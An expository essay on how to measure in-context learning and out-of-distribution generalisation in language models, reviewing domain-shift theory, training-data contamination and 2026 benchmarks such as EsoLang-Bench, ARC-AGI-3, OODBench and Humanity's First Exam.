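- Accuracy fell slightly as the test data moved away from the examples. It fell most for prompts with worked steps, which were also the best prompts for four of the tasks.

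Formally similar tasks yielded very different accuracies. Finding "abcabb" and checking a route through a maze both belong to the finite class, but the best average accuracy was 94% for the first and 63% for the second. De Wynter concludes from this unevenness and the sensitivity to new distributions that in-context learning is a form of learning but not a robust one, and that its ability to generalise across tasks is limited. In the milder abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference, de Wynter also calls it "an effective learning paradigm".

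### Does uneven accuracy mean limited generality?

The models' performance does vary between tasks. In eight of the nine tasks, the best prompt included some description of the task, and the description for counting zeros stated the rule, so those scores partly reflect how well a model applies a rule it has been given. When random words replaced the instructions, the models had only the examples to learn from, and the gap between their scores on the string task and the maze task grew to 38 points, with maze scores barely better than guessing.

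It is less clear that the two tasks are similar in ways that matter for learning. A machine that looks for "abcabb" needs only seven internal states, one for each number of letters matched so far, from zero to six. A machine that reads a maze once and then checks a route has to remember where the walls are, and 20 squares that may or may not be walls allow over a million layouts. The maze inputs were also about ten times as long. Both tasks count as finite because the mazes have a limited size, but finite tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. The number of states doesn't fully explain the models' performance, however, because they did worse at counting zeros, which requires only two states, than at finding "abcabb".

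Conventional algorithms also had uneven results. Their best scores ranged from 72% to 95%, and their accuracy also fell on new distributions in every task de Wynter tested them on except counting zeros. Few people would conclude from this that a decision tree doesn't learn. The algorithms' higher scores on three tasks don't show that they learn more efficiently, because they had 2,000 training examples and a prompt had at most 100.

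The models are also old, and they had to answer in three tokens or fewer except when the prompts included worked steps. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps themselves, and expects them to do better but still perform unevenly. The experiments are strong evidence that success on one task doesn't reliably predict success on another that looks similar. They don't establish a general limit on learning from context, least of all for current models that can reason at length before answering.

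### Instructions, role play and time series

Lampinen and colleagues treat learning from labelled examples as only one narrow case of in-context learning, and describe how models use other kinds of context. Adding explanations to the examples can improve a model's answers. In one early experiment they cite, a prompt that introduced the answer as the work of a "masterful French translator" produced better translations than a simple few-shot prompt. Models can also continue a series of measurements about as well as specialised forecasting programs, even though the series is not clearly divided into inputs and labels.

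On this view, de Wynter's prompts with descriptions test in-context learning as much as the prompts with examples alone do. De Wynter requires a low error rate on any distribution, while Lampinen and colleagues require only that the context improve the model's predictions in a non-trivial way. They consider the objection that this standard makes the term empty. They reply that a model has clearly learned something if it reads a truly new definition and then uses it to answer questions correctly, and that simpler uses of context differ only in degree.

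That is a reasonable defence of the word "learning", but it doesn't provide a measure. Lampinen and colleagues more usefully propose asking three questions about any case of in-context learning: how new the material is, in how many forms the model can learn it, and how flexibly it can apply what it learns. In the toy example, a tester could explain in words what "foo" and "bar" mean instead of giving examples. She could then ask the model to label restaurant reviews, write a "foo" review or state the rule. A model that merely matches new reviews to similar ones in the prompt should struggle with the last two requests. Lampinen and colleagues give only a few illustrations of such flexibility, and they note that researchers have studied it much less than learning from examples.

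*CL-bench* (2026) applies the broader view to realistic material. Its 1,899 tasks require new knowledge from 500 supplied contexts, and each task has about 17 grading criteria on average. The best model in the original evaluation, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Newer models have since replaced it, so this figure is weak evidence of what models can do now. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to learn the new material or may have learned it but applied it incorrectly.

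### What the measure must specify

A precise measure of in-context learning needs a baseline with no examples and a second with wrong or random labels. Krishna Kumar asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether pairs of questions had the same meaning. The model answered correctly 40.6% of the time with no examples and 78.4% with eight correctly labelled ones, a gain of 37.8 points. With eight examples whose labels were all reversed, it still scored 71.6%. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on correct labels, and a tester who reported only the gain over the first baseline would greatly overstate how much the model had learned from those labels.

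The number of examples matters just as much. When the prompt contained only examples, the models de Wynter tested averaged 9% accuracy at filling a gap in a maze path after two examples, and 77% after 100. The 9% is far below chance because the tests counted answers in the wrong format as errors. The early part of a curve of accuracy against number of examples can therefore show a model learning the answer format rather than the task. Reporting the whole curve avoids an arbitrary choice of how many examples to use. Kossen and colleagues obtained it with little compute, since a model that reads a prompt with 50 examples also produces a prediction for each label along the way.

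Finally, the tester must show that the mapping is new, for example by using private messages or by assigning labels at random for each prompt. An office testing a model on its filing system could shuffle the codes each time, so that the training data could not reveal which code means "complaint" and which means "invoice". But the model may already be able to tell complaints from invoices. To test whether it can learn a new category as well as a new name, the office would have to file its emails by an arbitrary rule, such as whether the digits of the order number add up to more than 20.

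## What counts as out of distribution for a large model

A test of out-of-distribution generalisation requires a kind of input that is new to the model. This is much harder to establish than the novelty of a single rule. An office that files its emails by an arbitrary rule, for example, can be fairly sure that the rule is new to the model. The usual definition of "out of distribution" comes from research in which the experimenters chose the training data themselves.

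### The classical setting

A model h learns from examples drawn from a distribution P and then meets examples drawn from another distribution Q. Each example consists of an input x and a correct answer y. The model generalises out of distribution if its error under Q is low:

error_Q(h) = probability that h(x) ≠ y when (x, y) comes from Q

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways P and Q can differ. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and answers stays the same, so P(x) ≠ Q(x) and P(y | x) = Q(y | x). In a semantic shift, often called a concept shift, that relation changes, so P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x).

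Suppose a company trains a spam filter on its current users' emails and then gives it to a new user. If she is an architect who receives far more large attachments than the others but agrees with them about what is spam, only the inputs have shifted. If she works for a drug company and wants to read the Viagra adverts that everyone else deletes, the relation between emails and labels has shifted. The filter then needs information about her, because general knowledge about spam doesn't reveal what she wants. A language model could get this information from its prompt. The reversed labels in the previous section were a shift of this kind.

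### A bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for classifiers that answer yes or no:

error_Q(h) ≤ error_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

A classifier's error on the new distribution is at most the sum of its error on the training distribution, a measure of how much the two input distributions differ, and the combined error of the best single classifier across both distributions.

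The difference d depends on the class of classifiers the learner chooses from. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some share of the inputs from P and some share of the inputs from Q, and ½ d(P, Q) is the largest gap between those two shares across all pairs. The term λ is the lowest error_P + error_Q that a single classifier in the class can reach.

Suppose the spam filter gets 2% of the current users' emails wrong. Two possible filters that treat attachments differently disagree on 5% of those emails and on 15% of the architect's. If no other pair of filters has a larger gap between the two disagreement rates, ½ d is 10 percentage points. If the best single filter gets 1% wrong for the current users and 2% for the architect, λ is 3 percentage points. The error on the architect's emails is then at most 2 + 10 + 3 = 15%. For the drug company's employee, λ is much larger because no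 single filter suits both her and the others.

An outside tester can't compute any of the three terms if the developer keeps P secret. Measuring error_P requires inputs from P with their correct answers. Estimating d requires inputs from both distributions but no answers, because the tester can train a classifier to tell which distribution each input came from. If ½ d is 10 points, the best possible classifier is right 55% of the time. Finding λ requires inputs with correct answers from both distributions and a search through every classifier in the class. Researchers typically assume that λ is small, as *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) acknowledges. The tester can measure error_Q, but that is the quantity the bound is meant to predict.

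Disclosure alone would not make the bound useful for a large model. Estimating d from samples adds a term that grows with the variety of functions in the class. Even for a class with a VC dimension of 1,000 (the largest set it can label in every possible way has 1,000 inputs), estimating d from a million inputs per distribution adds 68 percentage points to the bound at 95% confidence. Large networks can represent a far greater variety of functions than such a class. The bound is still a good guide to what generalisation depends on.

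### More than one training distribution

A language model is trained in stages on different data, so it has no single training distribution P. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines "out of distribution" separately for each stage. An input is out of distribution for a stage if it is improbable under that stage's data distribution or falls outside the data's estimated range. It is out of distribution for the model if it is out of distribution for any stage that matters to the task.

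The bank's assistant from the opening section was probably pretrained on plenty of Welsh, but the examples that taught it to protect account details were all in English. A request in Welsh is therefore in distribution for pretraining but out of distribution for fine-tuning. If the assistant reveals the details, its privacy training probably did not carry over to Welsh, and teaching it more Welsh would not help.

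Q is also harder to specify than in the classical setting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a language-model benchmark as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges. A benchmark could therefore be out of distribution even if the model has seen similar questions, for example if it requires an unfamiliar answer format such as a single letter.

### Four definitions and three cases

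For any one stage, there are at least four ways to define "out of distribution": outside the support of the training data, improbable under their distribution, a new combination of familiar parts, or unfamiliar relative to the model's own representations. Three cases show how much they differ:

- A sentence in plain English that nobody has written before, such as "The dentist lent her accordion to a retired lighthouse keeper."
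- Addition in base 9, where 57 + 26 = 84, because 7 + 6 makes one nine and four left over. In ordinary arithmetic the answer is 83.
- A program in an obscure language that has an online manual but few users.

The support of a distribution is the set of texts with a probability above zero. Testers can't observe it, so they may check instead whether a text appears in the training data. By that standard nearly every long text is out of distribution. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, searched the Pile, an open training dataset of 334 billion tokens, for passages from Reddit posts and scientific papers written after it was collected. Although the Pile contains a great deal of both kinds of text, it lacked 98% of the ten-token sequences and practically all of the 100-token sequences. It lacked only 5% of the two-token sequences.

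A text can be missing from the data and still lie within the support. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) drew short sequences from a collection of web pages. For sequences of three or more tokens, there was still a significant chance of drawing a new one after 10 million draws. The sentence about the dentist is likewise new but within the support.

A geometric version of the definition has the same defect. It represents each example as a point and counts a new point as inside the data if it is a weighted average of training points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that this almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions. If points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the number of training points must exceed roughly 2^(d/2)/d for a new point to be likely to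 fall inside, which is 11 trillion for d = 100. The paper also reports that in 10 of the 512 dimensions a trained network uses to represent images, 90% of the test images from a standard collection were inside the training data, but in 30 dimensions 1% were. Image models work well anyway, so being outside the data in this sense is a poor predictor of failure.

Taking "all web text" as the distribution leads to the opposite problem. People can post any string of characters online, so almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero, and all three cases are in distribution. The label then hides real differences in what a model has learned, as happened with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP seemed to generalise from photographs to sketches and paintings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that at least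 7.9% of a web collection used to train it, about 16 million images, were sketches, paintings or similar. They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million photographs and compared it with a version trained on 57 million images drawn at random from the collection:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on sketches, paintings and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
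| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |

Much of CLIP's apparent generalisation therefore came from training on similar pictures. A researcher who treated the whole web as one distribution would have no reason to run this comparison.

Counting a text as out of distribution when its probability falls below a threshold seems to avoid both extremes, but long texts can fall below the threshold even when they are ordinary, because a text's probability shrinks with its length. At an average log loss of 3 nats per token, a 20-token sentence has a probability of about 10^−26, and an ordinary page has a far smaller one. Averaging the log loss over the tokens corrects for length, and the sentence about the dentist then scores as fairly normal. But so does any text that repeats itself, while a list of serial numbers scores as strange even if the training data were full of such lists. If P is secret, testers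 also have to take the probabilities from a model, often the one they are testing.

Whether base 9 addition counts as out of distribution also depends on whether the tester scores the answer alone or together with an explanation of base 9. The answer "84" is very improbable after "57 + 26 =", but it should be much more probable if an explanation of base 9 comes first.

Defining the term by new combinations comes closer to what people usually mean by generalisation. In base 9 addition, the digits, the procedure and the idea of other bases are all familiar, but a model has to combine them in a way that is rare in its training data. It is hard to decide what counts as a part, though. The sentence about the dentist is a new combination of words, as is most of what anyone writes, but its grammatical patterns are entirely familiar. Wang and colleagues use "compositional shift" slightly differently,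 to mean a shift in several respects at once. Their example is a doctor who asks about a new drug for an unfamiliar group of patients in an unusual format.

Under the remaining definition, an input is out of distribution if the model processes it in an unusual way. Checking this requires access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally from the input, but not to the training data.

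| Definition | New English sentence | Addition in base 9 | Program in an obscure language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the training data | Out | Out for long numbers, perhaps in for short ones | Out, unless copied |
| Improbable for its length | In | Depends on whether the explanation counts | Probably out at first, less so as the program goes on |
| New combination of familiar parts | Depends on the choice of parts | Out | Out if the manual taught the parts |
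| Unfamiliar to the model | Probably in | Unknown until measured | Unknown until measured |

A test report that calls its items "out of distribution" without defining the term is therefore almost uninformative. Of the four definitions, the most useful for safety work is probably the one based on new combinations, applied to a named training stage, provided the tester lists the parts being combined in advance.

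### OODBench and the trouble with categories

Image researchers used to train a classifier on a fixed list of categories, such as cats and dogs, and count any other category as out of distribution. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that this definition fails for large vision-language models, which take both images and text. These models learn from loosely labelled web data with no fixed list of categories, and the concepts in it have no sharp boundaries. When the training data is undisclosed, nobody can verify that a category was absent from it. Testing on extremely rare objects doesn't guarantee that they are new to the model, and such a test has little to do with ordinary use.

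Lin and colleagues look for unusual instances of common categories. They count an object as out of distribution if it has little to do with the main content of the picture or appears in an abnormal form. To find such objects, they gave labelled images from four public collections of everyday and street scenes to two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, which score how well an image matches a label. They selected an object if its correct label scored below 0.05 or another label scored higher, and people then checked samples of the selected objects. Objects selected by only one model form an easier set, and objects selected by both form a harder one. The two sets together contain about 40,000 questions of the type "Does this image contain a bicycle?"

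The older model GPT-4o answered 92% of ordinary questions correctly, 73% of the easier set and 65% of the harder one. The benchmark clearly finds objects that models miss, but it is less clear that these objects are outside the models' training distribution. A bicycle half hidden at the edge of a photograph is hard to recognise even for a model trained on thousands of pictures of bicycles. One of the four collections, COCO, is also a common source of training data, as Lin and colleagues themselves note.

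For open models, Lin and colleagues report that overlap between comparable examples and the training data was negligible in 49 of 50 cases. For closed models, they infer that the items are out of distribution because scores fall. This is circular, since the out-of-distribution label was supposed to explain the fall. The same reasoning influenced the benchmark's design, as they compared selections made by one to four scoring models and preferred two, partly because the tested models generally did worst on that selection. OODBench is best read as a test of hard instances of common objects.

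### A clean case built from typos

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, took the opposite approach and built a case where they could be fairly confident about what was new to the model. They trained a language model with 25 million parameters on 650 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. They added typos to stories the model had not seen, changing a chosen share of the words without altering their length. Each character was a single token, so a typo could not change how the text was split into tokens.

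To see how the model reacted, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's activations as a combination of features, with only a few active at a time. For each token, it turns the activations x into feature strengths z and then tries to reconstruct x from them:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), reconstruction = Dz

W, b and D are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The autoencoder had 4,096 features for 512 activations and was trained on the same stories. In the model's sixth layer, stories with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more features than the clean versions, and the increase was almost proportional to the share of misspelt words.

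Suresh and colleagues combined the features and the reconstruction error into an "energy score":

energy = reconstruction error / s + sum over features of zᵢ × log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. A feature that is active on 1% of examples adds 4.6 for each unit of strength, while one that is active on half adds nothing. The average score rose from 527.9 to 568.7 when half the words had typos. When a fifth of the words had typos, the scores overlapped too heavily with those of clean text to reliably identify an individual altered story.

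The set-up is much cleaner than anything possible with a commercial model, although Suresh and colleagues assumed without checking that the stories contained no typos. It is less clear what the score measures. On the same texts, its correlation with two established measures of unfamiliarity was below 0.09. Suresh and colleagues take this as a sign that their score captures something distinct, and it did select better examples for teaching the model to read typos. But by the standard of convergent validity, three measures of the same property should agree more than that, so at least some of them measure something else.

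Typos also activated extra features in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model whose web training data almost certainly contained many misspellings. Extra features may therefore indicate text that is noisy or hard to process, whether or not it is new to the model. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) uses a related method and trains a small additional model on how activations change between layers. Any such method needs a test case with known training data, like TinyStories, to show that its score tracks whether text resembles that data.

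### How test items get into training data

Researchers can check for contamination directly when developers publish their training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates", which are training examples that teach the solution to a test item in different words. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the data from later stages. For example, one test item is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained another function that does this.

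Every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The filters that developers use to remove test items from training data mostly look for shared strings of text. No single filter caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all of them together caught 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and under 1% of those for MBPP. The later training data also contained exact copies of about half of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic. The Olmo team has since removed these copies.

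Contamination can also raise scores on items that have no duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. The model's accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to 86–88%. In a more realistic experiment, each duplicated item had four rewritten versions among 10,000 training examples. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than versions trained on clean data, though for Olmo 3 this was partly because the clean version got worse.

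They call this shallow generalisation because accuracy on a related detective test stayed flat. But Olmo 3 scored 28% on that test, where guessing would score 24%, so the flat result is weak evidence. Training on rewritten MBPP problems did raise accuracy on a related programming test, from 55% to 67%. The gains on items without duplicates are much better established than the claim that the generalisation is shallow. Because of those gains, searching the training data for each test item can't prove that a test is out of distribution.

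### What each remedy gives up

When training data are open, a tester can search them for an obscure language or for sums in base 9 instead of guessing whether the model has seen them. But few developers publish all their data, and the models from those that do may not resemble the strongest ones. The search is also incomplete. Spiesberger and colleagues had the resources to search only a small part of the pretraining text, and a manual check found that the language model they used to judge possible duplicates missed 30% of one type.

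Training a model from scratch lets the tester control P, as with the photographs and the stories without typos, but she gives up scale, and with it some of the abilities she may want to test. Her control also depends on how accurately the data are sorted. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used an automatic classifier that was correct for 98% of the images it labelled as photographs, so some sketches probably remained among them.

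Text written after a model was trained can be used to test a closed model, as long as the developer gives an honest cut-off date. This is much safer than holding back part of an old collection. Merrill and colleagues found that a quarter of the documents in the Pile's test portion shared a 50-token passage with the training portion. But new text is seldom a new kind of text. News reports, for example, keep following the same conventions. Such a test also stops being valid once developers train on it.

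Finally, a program can generate a small world with invented objects, names and rules, and then write questions about it. The tester knows every rule and can calculate the right answers, and random choices make it very unlikely that any particular world was in the training data. But the worlds are unrealistic, so good performance in them may not carry over to a bank or a hospital. They also share a generator, so a new world may not be out of distribution for a model trained on earlier ones. Training on regenerated MuSR stories raised accuracy on the unseen ones about as much as training on exact copies of the other items did.

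## Tests of out-of-distribution generalisation

Researchers who can't see a model's training data look for tasks that the data probably doesn't cover. They also have to show that a low score comes from the novelty of the tasks and not from their difficulty. The main designs use rare programming languages, abstract puzzles, invented worlds, small changes to easy questions, and toy models whose training data the researchers wrote.

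### Rare programming languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave models the same 80 programming problems in ordinary languages and in five "esoteric" ones, which are strange by design. A Whitespace program consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program reads like a play. Little code exists in these languages, and AI companies have no commercial reason to train models on them.

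All five languages can express any algorithm that Python can. For each problem, the model received the language's documentation in its prompt and had to write a program that passed six tests. There were 20 problems at each of four difficulty levels, ranging from adding two numbers to classic algorithms such as finding the longest increasing subsequence. The table gives the best result from any of the five models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

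| Language | Projects on the code-sharing site GitHub | Problems solved from documentation alone | Problems solved with the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 80 | 80 |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2 | 5 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 5 | 9 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2 | 2 |

Models solved problems in esoteric languages only at the easiest level. The best result, 9 out of 80 (11.2%), came from GPT-5.4 when it could run its program, read the errors and revise it up to five times. Adding three worked programs to the prompt raised average accuracy across all models and languages only from 1.3% to 1.5%. Sharma and Chopra report a rise of 0.8 points, which matches the change in the best score for each language. In an earlier experiment they cite, examples raised accuracy in Pyth, which derives from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples may help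 more when the new language resembles a familiar one.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores mainly to scarce training data. They argue that difficulty alone can't explain the scores, because models can solve olympiad mathematics and write good code in less common languages such as Rust. But this shows only that models can solve some hard problems. Brainfuck has eight commands, and programmers must move along a tape of memory cells one step at a time, so an experienced Python programmer would struggle with it too. Scarcity also fits the scores poorly, since Whitespace has more projects on GitHub than Befunge-98 but models score much worse in it. As Sharma and Chopra acknowledge, isolating the effect of scarcity would require training models on different amounts of an artificial language of matched complexity.

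The errors are more informative than the total scores because they distinguish two kinds of failure. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of GPT-5.4's first attempts broke the language's grammar and never ran. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98 only 15% to 20% did, and more of the programs ran but gave the wrong output. The model had not learned the grammar of the first three languages from the documentation, while in the other two it had learned the grammar but could not translate the algorithm. These scores date from May 2026 at the latest, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are poor evidence of what models can do now.

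### Abstract puzzles

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Skill alone is a poor guide, he argued, because a developer can obtain it on any one task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice. In simplified form, for tasks on which the system reaches a required level of skill, his definition is:

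intelligence = average over tasks of generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system practised on. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. If two systems reach the same skill on a task, but one needed ten times as much prior knowledge and experience, that system scores a tenth as high. Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs that do certain jobs, which nobody can compute in general. For a commercial model, a tester would also need to know what was in the training data.

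ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, is Chollet's practical substitute. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects and counting. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions and no stated goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, it scores each level by how many actions a model needs:

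level score = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model scores 1%. An overall score can be hard to interpret. A model that completed every level with 26% more actions than the human would score 63%, and so would a model that matched the human on levels worth 63% of the marks and failed all the others.

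| Reported in 2026 | Model | Set-up | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Official | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100% |

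The September score is from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The last two scores are from EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Models have also come close to the maximum score on the older versions. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first and 90.4% on the second. Faisal reports that the winner of the foundation's 2026 contest scored 91.25% on the second version, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

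The test set-up affects scores nearly as much as the model does. The official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game afresh every time. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material when the context filled up, and the score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. That is almost a fivefold rise, so the tripling in the title may refer to a different set of games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that such settings are fair if they are general and available to all users. He objects to software made specially for the test. The foundation has good reason to rule out such software, because the older model Opus 4.6, when run with hand-made software, scored 97.1% on a game the software's makers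 knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

High scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that models can solve games they have not seen in about as few actions as people. They don't show how efficiently the models acquired that ability, because the formula counts only actions within a game and leaves out training. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games, Witness, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. ARC Prize attributes the ARC-AGI-3 result to better reasoning. Better reasoning and practice on similar puzzles may both have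 contributed, but any improvement that came from practice would count for less under Chollet's definition.

### Invented worlds

A tester can also invent the laws of a small world and ask a model to discover them by experiment. A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, took this approach in 2025. Its pilot study used hidden rules about lists of whole numbers, such as "the numbers must increase". The model proposed lists, was told whether each fitted the rule, and revised its hypothesis. Most models did badly, though the best showed some promise. The team then tested models in toy domains with randomly generated scientific laws. Leading models could form and test hypotheses about these laws, but not reliably.

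The pilot resembles an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, who told people that 2, 4, 6 fitted his rule and let them propose other triples. Only about a fifth found the rule, which was that the numbers increase. The example misleadingly suggests even numbers or steps of two, so their success rate is not a fair baseline for the models. But the experiment shows that people can fail to find a simple rule even when the task is within their experience.

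Two more recent tests use the same idea. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, describes an AI scientist called Albert that has up to 24 hours to find the hidden rules of virtual worlds in chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Albert uses simulated instruments, so the test measures how it searches for an explanation without the practical difficulties of a laboratory. Hugging Face, an AI company, tested 12 models on a version of Eleusis, a card game in which players work out a secret rule by playing cards. Each turn, the model also decides whether to guess the rule. All 12 were overconfident, and a model's willingness to guess affected its score almost as much as its ability to find the rule.

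A single score from such a game therefore reflects both how well a model learns a new rule and how well it judges when it has learned it. In one simulated physics world, the model that best predicted how particles would move was not the one that best explained the laws. Testers should score these abilities separately. They should also run a version of the world with real laws as a baseline, because a model that can't rediscover ordinary gravity with the same instruments probably has a problem with experiments in general.

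### Close variants of easy questions

The tests described so far try to move far from the training data, whereas *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) makes only small changes to questions that most people find easy. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants. Someone who has really learned to read colours off a sign should be able to answer all four variants of that question.

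Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, tested 18 models and compared several scores:

- Pass@1 is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on a single attempt. The five best models reached 96% to 98%.
- Family pass@4 gives credit for success on at least one of four attempts. The five best reached 100%.
- Family pass^4 requires consistent success across both repeated attempts and the variants in a family. The five best averaged 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%.

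The gap between the last two scores ranged from 7.6 points for the most reliable model to 80.1 for the least. Kelly and colleagues reasonably treat this gap as a measure of unreliability, but it is weaker evidence that models fail to generalise across variants. Each model gives 16 answers per family, four for each of four variants. If a model got each answer right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right in only 61% of families. The best models do much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families. To find out whether the variants themselves cause errors, a tester should compare consistency over 16 attempts at one question with consistency over four attempts at each of four variants.

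Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. A model may misread the neon sign because its visual perception is weak, even if its training data included thousands of such signs.

The scores also can't be used to estimate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because between May and June 2026 the team kept a candidate question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This filter keeps the test from being trivial.

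### Reversed roles in small models

For *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch, so they knew exactly what was new at test time. Each prompt contains an example of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, followed by the first two tokens of a second example, which the network has to complete by the same rule. For instance, the answer after "k7 m2 k7 k9 m5" is "k9", because the first three tokens follow ABA, while the answer after "k7 m2 m2 k9 m5" is "m5".

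In some training sets, certain tokens played only role A and others only role B. For example, tokens beginning with k might always play A and those beginning with m always play B. A network could then learn a shortcut, copying the fourth token if the third begins with k and the fifth if it begins with m. This works perfectly in training. Li and Webb then swapped the roles. In "m2 k7 m2 m5 k9" the rule is ABA and the answer is "m5", but the shortcut gives "k9".

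The reversed test showed which networks relied on a shortcut. An ordinary test couldn't, because all the networks performed almost perfectly on new prompts that kept the roles from training. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, transformers whose training tokens all had fixed roles failed the reversed test, while those trained on a larger vocabulary passed. With 10,000 tokens, even a simple network without attention heads got a perfect score.

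Li and Webb also looked for an internal representation of the rule. They averaged the network's activations at the third token over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts, to get two vectors, e_A and e_B. In a new ABA prompt, they then changed the activations z at that token:

z ← z − e_A + e_B

If the network represents the rule separately from the tokens, this should make it answer as if the rule were ABB. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which it does. The rate fell from 98% when no tokens had fixed roles to almost 0% when all of them did. More varied data raised it. With 100 tokens, the flip rate was 5% in networks trained on two rules and 95% in those trained on ten. Long training also raised the rate in networks with small vocabularies, well after their accuracy had stopped improving.

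This is good evidence that varied training data helps small networks learn a rule that still works when the tokens change. The result may not apply to large models, which train on mixed data in several stages. Li and Webb note that their networks developed only part of the mechanism that other researchers had found in large language models.

### Novelty or difficulty

The reversed test also matches difficulty more closely than the other tests do. The original and reversed prompts have the same length, rules and tokens, so they are equally hard for anyone who knows the rule. If a network does worse on the reversed prompts, novelty is almost certainly the cause.

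| Test | What testers compare the score with | What may differ besides novelty |
|---|---|---|
| EsoLang-Bench | The same problems in Python | The languages are harder to write |
| ARC-AGI-3 | First-time human players | People and models start with different knowledge |
| Invented worlds | Usually no direct baseline | The hidden laws may be complicated |
| Humanity's First Exam | Repeated attempts and close variants | The model may see poorly or make random slips |
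| Reversed roles | Prompts with the original roles | Almost nothing |

Comparing models with people rules out tasks that are impossible or badly worded. But a task that people can do may still be hard for a model for reasons other than its novelty. For example, people have practised seeing all their lives, while a language model may have been trained mostly on text.

A better control is a second model that has trained on the new kind of data. If P is the original distribution and Q the new one, then:

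ordinary gap = score on P − score on Q, for a model trained on P

cost of novelty = score on Q of a model trained on Q − score on Q of a model trained on P

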